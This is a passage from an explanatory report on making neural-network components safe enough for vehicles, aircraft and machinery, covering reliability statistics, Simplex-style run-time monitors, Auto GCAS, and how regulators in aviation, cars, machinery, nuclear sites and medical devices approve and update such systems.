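| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

Only 22 of the nearly 25,000 people in the data were in fog at dawn or dusk, so the overall figure is almost no guide to that situation, however precise it looks. The method adds one success and one failure to the counts for each situation, so the estimate for fog is (5 + 1) ÷ (22 + 2), or 25 percent. It also reports how uncertain each estimate is. Engineers can then see whether they need to improve the network, collect more data or keep the vehicle out of those conditions.

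The method gets an overall figure by weighting each estimate by how often the situation occurs. Both the separate and overall estimates describe how often the network detects people, and neither is a limit on the accident rate. In both, missing a distant pedestrian counts as much as missing one directly ahead.

Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the list of situations is complete. If the network often misses people in dark clothes at night, an estimate for all clear nights will hide that, just as the overall figure hid the effect of fog. Adding clothing to the list would help but would leave less data for each situation. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so if an update made the network worse in fog, years of earlier successes could hide the change.

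## Limiting a learned component with conventional safeguards

Testing cannot show that a network fails as rarely as the most critical functions require. Designers can instead add conventional safeguards that keep the system safe when the network makes a mistake. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the safeguards work while the system is operating.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

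- The primary controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. Its only job is to keep the system safe, for example by braking.
- The monitor compares the state of the system with a safety boundary, and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states, from which the backup can always recover.

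The guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works, so a larger network does not make the safeguards harder to verify, but it does depend on the rest of the system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the primary controller and needs the backup and the switching logic to run correctly. If all three run on the same computer, a crash of that computer removes the protection.

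### Calculating when to switch

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres a second (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The braking distance is:

20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres

A monitor that waited until the gap was 25 metres would act too late, because switching takes time. Say it checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.4 seconds to reach full force. In the worst case, the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for that whole half-second. It covers 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres a second and only then starts to brake:

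10.25 + 21² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 37.8 metres

At 20 metres a second, the monitor must therefore switch while the gap is still at least 37.8 metres. Repeating the calculation for other speeds gives the whole switching boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, in which engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

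The boundary is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, a car that switches to the backup at 37.8 metres will hit the obstacle at about 13 metres a second (29 mph). Engineers could always assume wet roads, which would move the boundary to about 54 metres, but the backup would then interrupt normal driving more often.

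Few systems move simply enough for a formula like this. On an aircraft, the monitor can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre repeatedly and switch to it when the simulated path comes too close to danger. The simulation has to end in a condition the vehicle can hold, such as standing still for a car or circling in clear air for an aeroplane. Longer manoeuvres are harder to predict accurately.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. If the backup's latest plan is unsafe, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

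A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and wears out equipment, especially if the system keeps switching back and forth. Some safeguards therefore make the smallest change to the primary controller's command that keeps the system within the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues found that this gives smoother control, but it generally needs more computing power.

### Auto GCAS and its record

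The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same pattern to US fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the primary controller. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, at 5g in an F-16.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

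The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. According to Air Combat Command, flight tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of service, engineers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.18 percent of recoveries fail. But the count leaves out any dive in which the system should have acted but did not.

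The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

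This record is good evidence for the pattern, but Auto GCAS has an easier task than a safeguard on a self-driving car. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The ground does not move, and the system never has to recognise anything in a camera image.

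### What ASTM F3269 requires

The US standards organisation ASTM standardises the pattern, mainly for uncrewed aircraft, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a part made for cars.

Designers must add an input manager, which checks incoming data, as well as a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. They also set two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers a recovery, and crossing the outer one means the safeguards have failed. The space between them must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

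They must also work out the conditions in which a monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitors work in 95 percent of conditions and the recovery functions work in 95 percent, both could work in as few as 90 percent. The aircraft may use the system only in conditions where both work.

The harm that the complex function could cause determines the assurance level of the safeguards. If a network's mistake could be catastrophic, the safeguards around it need the strictest level, but the network itself can remain unassured. However, ASTM warns designers not to use safeguards to make up for a poor design.

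### How much risk remains

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 percent of those failures:

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

The monitor has made the system a hundred times safer. But some failures may also defeat the monitor, for example because thick fog affects the sensors of both. If that is true of 5 percent of failures, and the monitor misses 1 percent of the rest, the total is:

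10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

Improving the monitor in other ways helps very little, as the last column shows.

| Failures that also defeat the monitor | Dangerous failures per hour, if it misses 1% of the rest | If it misses none of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

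Aviation's target for hazardous failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If this component fails once per 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss no more than one failure in 10,000 to meet that target. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 failures, all of them caught, or 30 million hours of operation. Engineers can cause failures deliberately to get results sooner, but they can only cause the kinds of failure they think of.

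Developers can also make shared failures less likely by giving the monitor different algorithms or sensors from the component's, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes. Even then, a single miss rate for the monitor can hide poor performance in some conditions, as Herd and colleagues found for a network's detection rate. Suppose the component fails 10⁻³ times per hour, half the time in clear weather and half in fog. If the monitor misses 1 percent of failures in clear weather and 10 percent in fog, the rate of missed failures is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 5.5 times what the clear-weather tests suggest.

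### Splitting an integrity level

The same arithmetic applies when designers use redundancy to reduce the work on each part. ISO 26262 lets carmakers divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each able to meet the requirement on its own. The elements may be developed to ASIL C and ASIL A, both to ASIL B, or one to ASIL D and the other under ordinary quality management.

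The last option suits a network limited by a conventional safeguard. The network that drives the vehicle is developed under ordinary quality management, while the monitor and backup meet ASIL D. Two networks at ASIL B would be much harder to justify, because they may not fail independently.

An integrity level describes how rigorously engineers developed a monitor, not the share of dangerous situations it can detect. ASIL D software can process every radar signal correctly and still miss a pedestrian who reflects no signal. Carmakers therefore need separate evidence that the monitor detects the network's failures and that the two rarely fail together.

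### Safety Nets: storing the right answer where the network is wrong

When a network has only a few numerical inputs, engineers can find its errors on a grid of input values before release and store the corrections. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, studied this method, called a Safety Net, in August 2026. They ran each network on every grid point and, wherever its advice was wrong, put the correct advice in a lookup table. In operation, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

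*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies the method to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, simplified relatives of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. It compares 120 network designs, each trained five times. Networks with three to five layers and about 50 to 100 neurons per layer worked best. Larger networks used more memory but did not reliably make fewer errors.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
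|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Layers and neurons chosen | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both Safety Nets would fit in a recent flight management computer, which has 512 MB of memory. The full ACAS X tables need at least 4 GiB, about 860 times as much as one Safety Net and 18 times as much as the other. The Safety Nets are also fast enough, because the aircraft needs new advice about once a second and they take less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop processor.

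However, the comparison with 4 GiB is generous, because the full ACAS X covers far more situations than these simplified systems. One byte can store a piece of advice, so a plain list of the correct advice at every grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Net in each case. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB. Compression could matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate would have over a billion states in each part of its table, but they did not build a Safety Net for it.

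The guarantee of correct advice covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, and some points are far apart. HorizontalCAS has grid points at distances of 5,000 and 7,000 feet but none between them, so it treats an intruder at 5,900 feet as if it were at 5,000. The original tables blend the values of neighbouring points instead, so their advice may differ from the Safety Net's.

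Earlier work by Damour and colleagues gave a guarantee that holds between the points. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and checked the network's advice throughout each box with verification tools. Where the tools could not confirm the advice, the system used the table. The guarantee covers every position in the boxes, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time remaining. The DLR study checks only individual points, but it covers eight values of that time for HorizontalCAS and 41 for VerticalCAS.

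Both methods make a network agree with a table, so any mistake in the table remains. Neither would work for a network that takes camera images, because there are far too many possible inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers can pair a neural network that processes camera images with an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how much an image differs from the training data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the network's output or switches to a backup.

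The safety cage in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is a detector of this kind. It let through about 7 percent of the network's false detections and rejected about 3 percent of the pedestrians within 50 metres that the network had correctly identified. A stricter threshold would catch more false detections but also reject more real pedestrians.

Error rates like these cause more trouble when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 93 percent of those but also flags 3 percent of ordinary images. In a million images, the detector would raise 93 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many false ones, but it would also delay the response to real ones.

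A network can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, such as a new type of car, and get a familiar one wrong, such as an ordinary pedestrian. A detector may also fail to flag something new, as happened when Luettig and colleagues connected an unfamiliar green light to ADIMA.

### Where safeguards fail

A stopping-distance monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same network that drives the car, and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives data showing a clear road and never switches to the backup controller. Designers can give the monitor its own radar or lidar, with simple software that detects any solid object ahead. *Synergistic Simplex* is part of a line of research that applies the Simplex pattern to perception in this way. But if the software cannot tell a child from an empty cardboard box, the car has to brake for boxes too in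 order to brake for children.

The safeguard can also cause an accident. If a navigation sensor is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore block recoveries when a supporting system has failed, which leaves the pilot without this protection. They also block recoveries during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb would endanger both aircraft.

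Safeguards on the same aircraft can conflict. For example, a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft may lead into a hillside. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One is to use separate monitors, which are easier to verify, but if they deal with one danger at a time, the aircraft may avoid the ground and then enter forbidden airspace. The other is to use a combined system, which can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers but costs more and takes longer to develop.

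Sometimes no safe state is within reach. A warehouse robot can stop almost at once, and an aircraft at altitude can usually circle. An aircraft about to land has much less room, and Auto GCAS must not activate during landings. The runway-steering system that Paul and colleagues studied has a similar problem when its three networks disagree, because the aircraft is still moving fast. If the only other way to steer is another learned component, engineers again need evidence that that component is reliable enough.

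## Who accepts the evidence

However well engineers limit a learned component, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a neural network detects people in camera images and a braking system stops the vehicle. Engineers could fit this design to a taxiing airliner, a car, a tractor that tows trailers around a port, or a vehicle that carries containers in a nuclear waste store. Much of the evidence would be the same, but different people would judge it in each case.

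| Where the function works | Who decides before use | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Aviation authority | Evidence from methods the authority has agreed to |
| Car in Europe | National approval authority | Set tests for emergency braking, or a safety case and audit for a driverless car |
| Port tractor in the EU | Manufacturer, after an independent body's assessment | The safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation |
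| Car in the US | Manufacturer | Its own certification that the car meets federal standards |
| Vehicle on a UK nuclear site | Site operator, with the regulator's permission for some steps | The operator's safety case |

### Approval by an authority

For the airliner, the company has to agree with the FAA or EASA on how to show that the system is safe. EASA's current guidance rules out a learned component if its failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, so the designers might need a conventional safeguard that can stop the aircraft without the network.

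A European carmaker needs type approval, a national authority's acceptance of a vehicle design, before it can sell cars built to that design. Germany's authority, the KBA, relies on expert reports from technical services. One such service, the German testing company TÜV SÜD, assesses the driving system, the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management. The process can be slow even for a single research vehicle. TU Braunschweig's *Level 4 RAION shuttle receives road approval* (2025) reports that the developers of a self-driving shuttle began working towards approval in 2023 and received it in December 2025.

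UN Regulation 152 sets pass-or-fail tests for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars with a human driver, such as braking for a dummy pedestrian crossing the road at 5 km/h. If a carmaker puts the same network in a driverless car, new UN rules also require a safety case.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted those rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's decisions. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries without type approval, such as the US. A country that votes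 for it must consider putting it into national law but does not have to.

Manufacturers have four main duties under the rules:

- They must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and independent auditors must examine it.
- They must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test methods are credible.
- They must write a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk.
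- They must monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems.

Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single measure of performance. A manufacturer can therefore use a mathematical proof, a runtime monitor or a statistical argument if it can explain why that evidence supports the claim.

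The weakness of the rules is that two authorities can legitimately disagree about what risk is "unreasonable". Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be easiest to satisfy. The drafters have prepared guidance with examples, which may reduce the differences, but GlobalAutoRegs says it adds no new obligations. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) its advocacy director called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

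Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from formal notification to object, so it is unlikely to take effect before January 2027.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that has type approval also needs government authorisation as self-driving. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

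The Act requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". ISO 21448, by contrast, lets each carmaker propose its own acceptance criterion. The British standard is higher than the average driver's, but nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash. Officials will have to define the phrase in terms engineers can measure, or judge vehicles case by case.

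### Independent assessment of machinery

A manufacturer of industrial machinery can usually assess its own product, declare that it meets EU law and attach the CE mark, which it needs to sell the machine in the EU. For some products it must first go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, extends that duty to some AI from 20 January 2027. It covers safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. For a complete machine, the compulsory assessment covers only the learned safety system. Manufacturers must also keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and make it possible to correct it at any time.

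The meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports Paul Newman, founder of the British company Oxa, as saying that manufacturers can no longer declare the safety of any machinery that relies on machine learning for safety functions. This is the broader and more cautious reading. The term could also mean only models that continue to learn in service, which most safety engineers would reject anyway. The rule would then not cover a pedestrian detector with fixed weights, although its errors are just as hard to predict from written requirements. The rule's purpose supports the broader reading, which the EU should state explicitly.

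### What TÜV SÜD certified for Oxa

The first prominent test of the new Machinery Regulation is a driverless tractor that moves trailers around ports, distribution centres and industrial yards. Oxa announced in December 2026 that TÜV SÜD had certified the tractor under the regulation. AI performs safety functions in the tractor by helping it perceive its surroundings and avoid collisions. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs such functions.

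Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's safety architecture, its use of AI in safety functions and its protection against system corruption. Oxa takes legal responsibility as manufacturer of the complete vehicle, including the driving software. Each operator must still assess the risks at its own site, such as blind corners or people on foot.

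Neither company appears to have published the certificate or the assessment report. The announcements do not give the operating domain, the integrity level, the test results or how often the network misses people. They also do not specify whether a conventional safeguard can stop the tractor if the network misses someone. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether TÜV SÜD accepted the system because the evidence about the network was strong or because the design depends little on the network, two grounds that could both be sound but would set very different precedents.

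The first tractors are going to Dubai, where EU certification has no direct legal force. European sales under the new rules can begin on 20 January 2027.

Earlier certificates for port tractors covered different things:

- In July 2025, TÜV SÜD assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of a tractor from the German company Fernride under the older Machinery Directive. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) presents this as certification of the tractor, but TÜV SÜD (2025) described it as preparing the way for further steps towards the CE mark.
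- Outrider, a US company, received a certificate based on TÜV SÜD's own framework for automated vehicles. Osborne (2025), in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment*, reports 14 safety mechanisms to deal with more than 200,000 hazards.
- Embotech received a type-examination certificate for driverless tractors on gated sites. According to EVMagz, it covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity.

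A buyer who sees only the TÜV SÜD name could easily think that these certificates are equivalent.

### How the AI Act treats products with their own safety laws

The EU AI Act has two lists of products that already have safety laws. Manufacturers of products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI as well as the product's own law. Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars. The EU instead takes the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

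The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes the change as a late amendment that was long contentious. The aim was to stop two laws from imposing overlapping duties on the same machine.

The port tractor will still face most of the same requirements, but through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add rules to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The new rules must also cover quality management, monitoring in service and reports of serious incidents. They have to apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

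Until then, notified bodies will work mainly from the regulation's general safety requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU recognises, can presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. Manufacturers may temporarily use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but those standards have been delayed, which the EU gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

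Medical devices stay in Section A. An X-ray machine, for example, might use a camera network to stop its moving arm from hitting the patient. A notified body already assesses the machine under medical-device law, and from 2 August 2028 the manufacturer must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

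The Commission must already take the high-risk requirements into account under some articles of the EU's aviation law, and the Omnibus extends this duty to seven more. EASA's proposed rules on AI (NPA 2025-07) respond to those requirements. The existing aviation authorities keep their powers.

The Omnibus also clarifies that AI software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. A program that chooses the tractor's most efficient route would normally not be a safety component, but one that sets the tractor's speed near workers would be.

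### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the US, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test cars, investigate complaints and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2021, for example, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and could trigger the emergency brakes.

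This arrangement lets carmakers introduce safety features without waiting for an official to understand them, and driving on public roads soon produces evidence that no test track could. But other road users bear the risk while that evidence builds up. Recall works best for frequent faults, such as needless braking that annoys thousands of drivers. A rare fault, such as a network failing to detect a pedestrian in an unusual coat, may show no pattern for years.

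The federal AEB standard also shows how little a fixed test can establish. If a car stops for a dummy in 20 runs out of 20, one can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate in such runs is below 14 percent. A carmaker could also train its network on the dummies used in the test. A fixed test is still useful as a minimum, because it is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and a car that fails it clearly needs more work.

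Existing standards can obstruct an unusual design while requiring little evidence about its software. Many were written for cars with a human driver, so Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed an exemption to charge for rides in a car with no steering wheel. Walford (2026), in *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*, reports that Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi in July 2026. A company that puts driving software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals does not need such an exemption.

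### Nuclear operators make their own case

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site must hold a licence and justify the safety of what it does there, and it cannot rely on a supplier's certificate alone. The law requires it to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether its safety case shows that it has done so.

The operator of the waste vehicle could first ask how much it needs the network. If the containers can survive a collision at 10 km/h, a mechanical speed limiter could remove most of the danger to the public, and the network would mainly protect workers. An authority that approved only the vehicle might never consider the containers.

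Although ONR's approach is goal-setting, it limits the reliability an operator can claim. For a simple safety system with several similar channels, its assessment principles generally limit claims about shared failures to no better than one in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, the limit may have to be one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000. A neural network is both complex and novel, so an operator who needed greater reliability would have to add a different kind of protection.

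### What Boeing assessed for itself

Authorities do not have enough staff to check every calculation for a new aircraft, so they delegate some of the work. In the US, the FAA authorises certain employees of a manufacturer to make findings on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail.

Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, in rare manoeuvres at high speed. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. By then the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, including assessments relevant to MCAS.

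The safety assessment of MCAS depended on pilots recognising an unintended activation and correcting it within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In its 2020 investigation, the US House transportation committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result. The crews in the accidents also faced repeated activations and several warnings at once, a combination Boeing had not tested. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

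Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event and never overpower the pilot. Congress changed the certification process in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about such systems, and the FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The FAA must also check assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates the related safety findings, except for routine tasks.

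The case is weaker evidence against all delegation than it may appear. Company engineers often know a design better than any official, and other countries' authorities, which largely accepted the FAA's judgement, did not catch the mistake either. The worse failure was that the FAA delegated the assessment of a new and powerful function without understanding it, while Boeing had a commercial reason to present it as a small change. An independent body such as TÜV SÜD would face the same problem if a manufacturer withheld a bad test result. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses this by making it a crime to withhold relevant safety information or give false information.

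Developers can omit evidence more easily when a component is learned, because they train many versions of a network, run thousands of tests and choose which results to present. The authority therefore needs access to the failed tests and rejected versions as well as the final score.

### Fixed methods against stated goals

Prescriptive rules require applicants to do specific things, such as achieve a given structural coverage or pass a given crash test, while goal-based rules specify what must be true and let applicants choose how to show it.

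The new UN regulation and British nuclear licensing are the most open to new kinds of evidence. The Machinery Regulation is also open in principle, because its standards are voluntary and its legal requirements are broad. In aviation, companies can use alternatives only if the authority agrees in advance, so most use the established standards. The emergency-braking tests are the narrowest. Designers can build the system as they like, but a carmaker has to pass the tests even if it has excellent evidence of another kind.

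Prescriptive rules let a small company estimate the cost before it starts and help an assessor treat competitors alike. An assessor is also harder to talk out of a failed test than out of a doubt about an argument. These benefits depend on the rules being right. DO-178C's objectives suit neural networks badly, because structural coverage reveals little about them and no objective covers whether the training images included night landings. Even established practice can be mistaken, as when Boeing made an assumption about pilots that was consistent with accepted methods at the time.

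A goal-based system can use better evidence as soon as researchers develop it, but it also gives a persuasive applicant more room to justify a weak design, as the Nimrod safety case showed. For learned components, the most defensible arrangement is for a public authority to set the level of safety and a few minimum tests, and let the applicant argue for the rest. Britain's Act comes closest to setting the level of safety, and the UN regulation comes closest to letting the applicant argue for the rest, although neither yet gives a number for the acceptable risk.

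### Whether the assessors know enough

Goal-based rules need assessors who can find flaws in unfamiliar arguments. EASA advises aviation authorities to work out early what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts someone else will have to assess independently. Methods for outside inspection are still new. *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität* (2026) describes what it calls the first trial of a method for checking autonomous vehicles in real traffic, carried out with a research car in Berlin in June 2026.

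To match assessors to the technology, the Digital Omnibus requires a notified body applying to work under the AI Act to state which kinds of AI it is competent to assess. There are separate codes for systems that process images, systems that learn from their environment and systems based on general-purpose models. A body competent to assess a medical image classifier could therefore not automatically assess a chatbot inside a medical device.

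The codes do not cover machinery, because it moved to Section B. The additions that the Commission must make to the Machinery Regulation concern the machines, and they need not reflect the AI Act's provisions on notified bodies. Bodies that assess machines must still be competent under the Machinery Regulation's own rules, but they need not show separately that they understand image-processing networks. This is a poor result for products such as Oxa's tractor, for which assessors have no harmonised AI standard to guide them.

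Independence is a separate problem from expertise. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, which gives it a reason to be lenient. TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD, certified the quality system of the French firm PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors found out in 2010. The EU later tightened its medical-device rules and required unannounced audits. A government authority avoids the commercial incentive but may lack specialists, who can earn far more at AI companies. Publishing a summary of the evidence behind each certificate would help with both problems, because other experts could check the assessor's reasoning.

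## How updates are approved after release

Approvals cover a particular version of a product. Test results, proofs and safety cases all concern one set of weights running on particular hardware, a combination engineers call a configuration. Once a developer retrains the network, that evidence describes the old version. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

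Developers find faults in service and need to fix them, so banning updates would not be safer. The draft aviation standard ED-324 excludes models that keep learning in service, but even a model with fixed weights may need retraining when a new camera is installed or an error is discovered.

### Why retraining can change any answer

If engineers change the runway warning described earlier so that it sounds after 12 cycles of disagreement instead of 10, they can trace which requirements, code and tests the change affects. They cannot trace the effects of changing a network's weights in the same way, because each weight can contribute to the answers for many different images.

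Suppose a simple detector gives every object one score for upright shape and another for contrast with the background. It adds the two scores, weighting the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, and the car brakes if the total is above 0.5. A signpost with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.58, so the car brakes for it needlessly. Retraining swaps the two weights, and the signpost's total falls to 0.42. But the total for a pedestrian in a dark coat, with scores of 1.0 and 0.15, also falls, from 0.66 to 0.49, so the car no longer brakes for the pedestrian.

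An overall accuracy score can hide this kind of loss:

| Test images | Number | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 9,900 | 9,702 (98%) | 9,801 (99%) |
| Pedestrians in dark clothes at night | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,792 (97.9%) | 9,861 (98.6%) |

The new version makes a third fewer errors overall but misses four times as many of the pedestrians who are hardest to see. A rule against worse performance on any listed group would block this update. If the test set had only 10 such pedestrians, however, the old version would detect nine and the new version six, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule also doesn't protect groups that aren't listed.

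### Approving a change before making it

The FDA can authorise certain changes in advance, under a power that Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

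- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it may happen. It also states whether every device will get the change or only those at certain hospitals, and whether software will install it automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

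The protocol is the most detailed part, and it has four components:

1. **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the people training the model.
2. **Retraining.** It states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
3. **Performance.** It fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it has any results. It compares the new version with the last one and with the original.
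4. **Release.** It explains how it will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

If an update fails its tests because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update.

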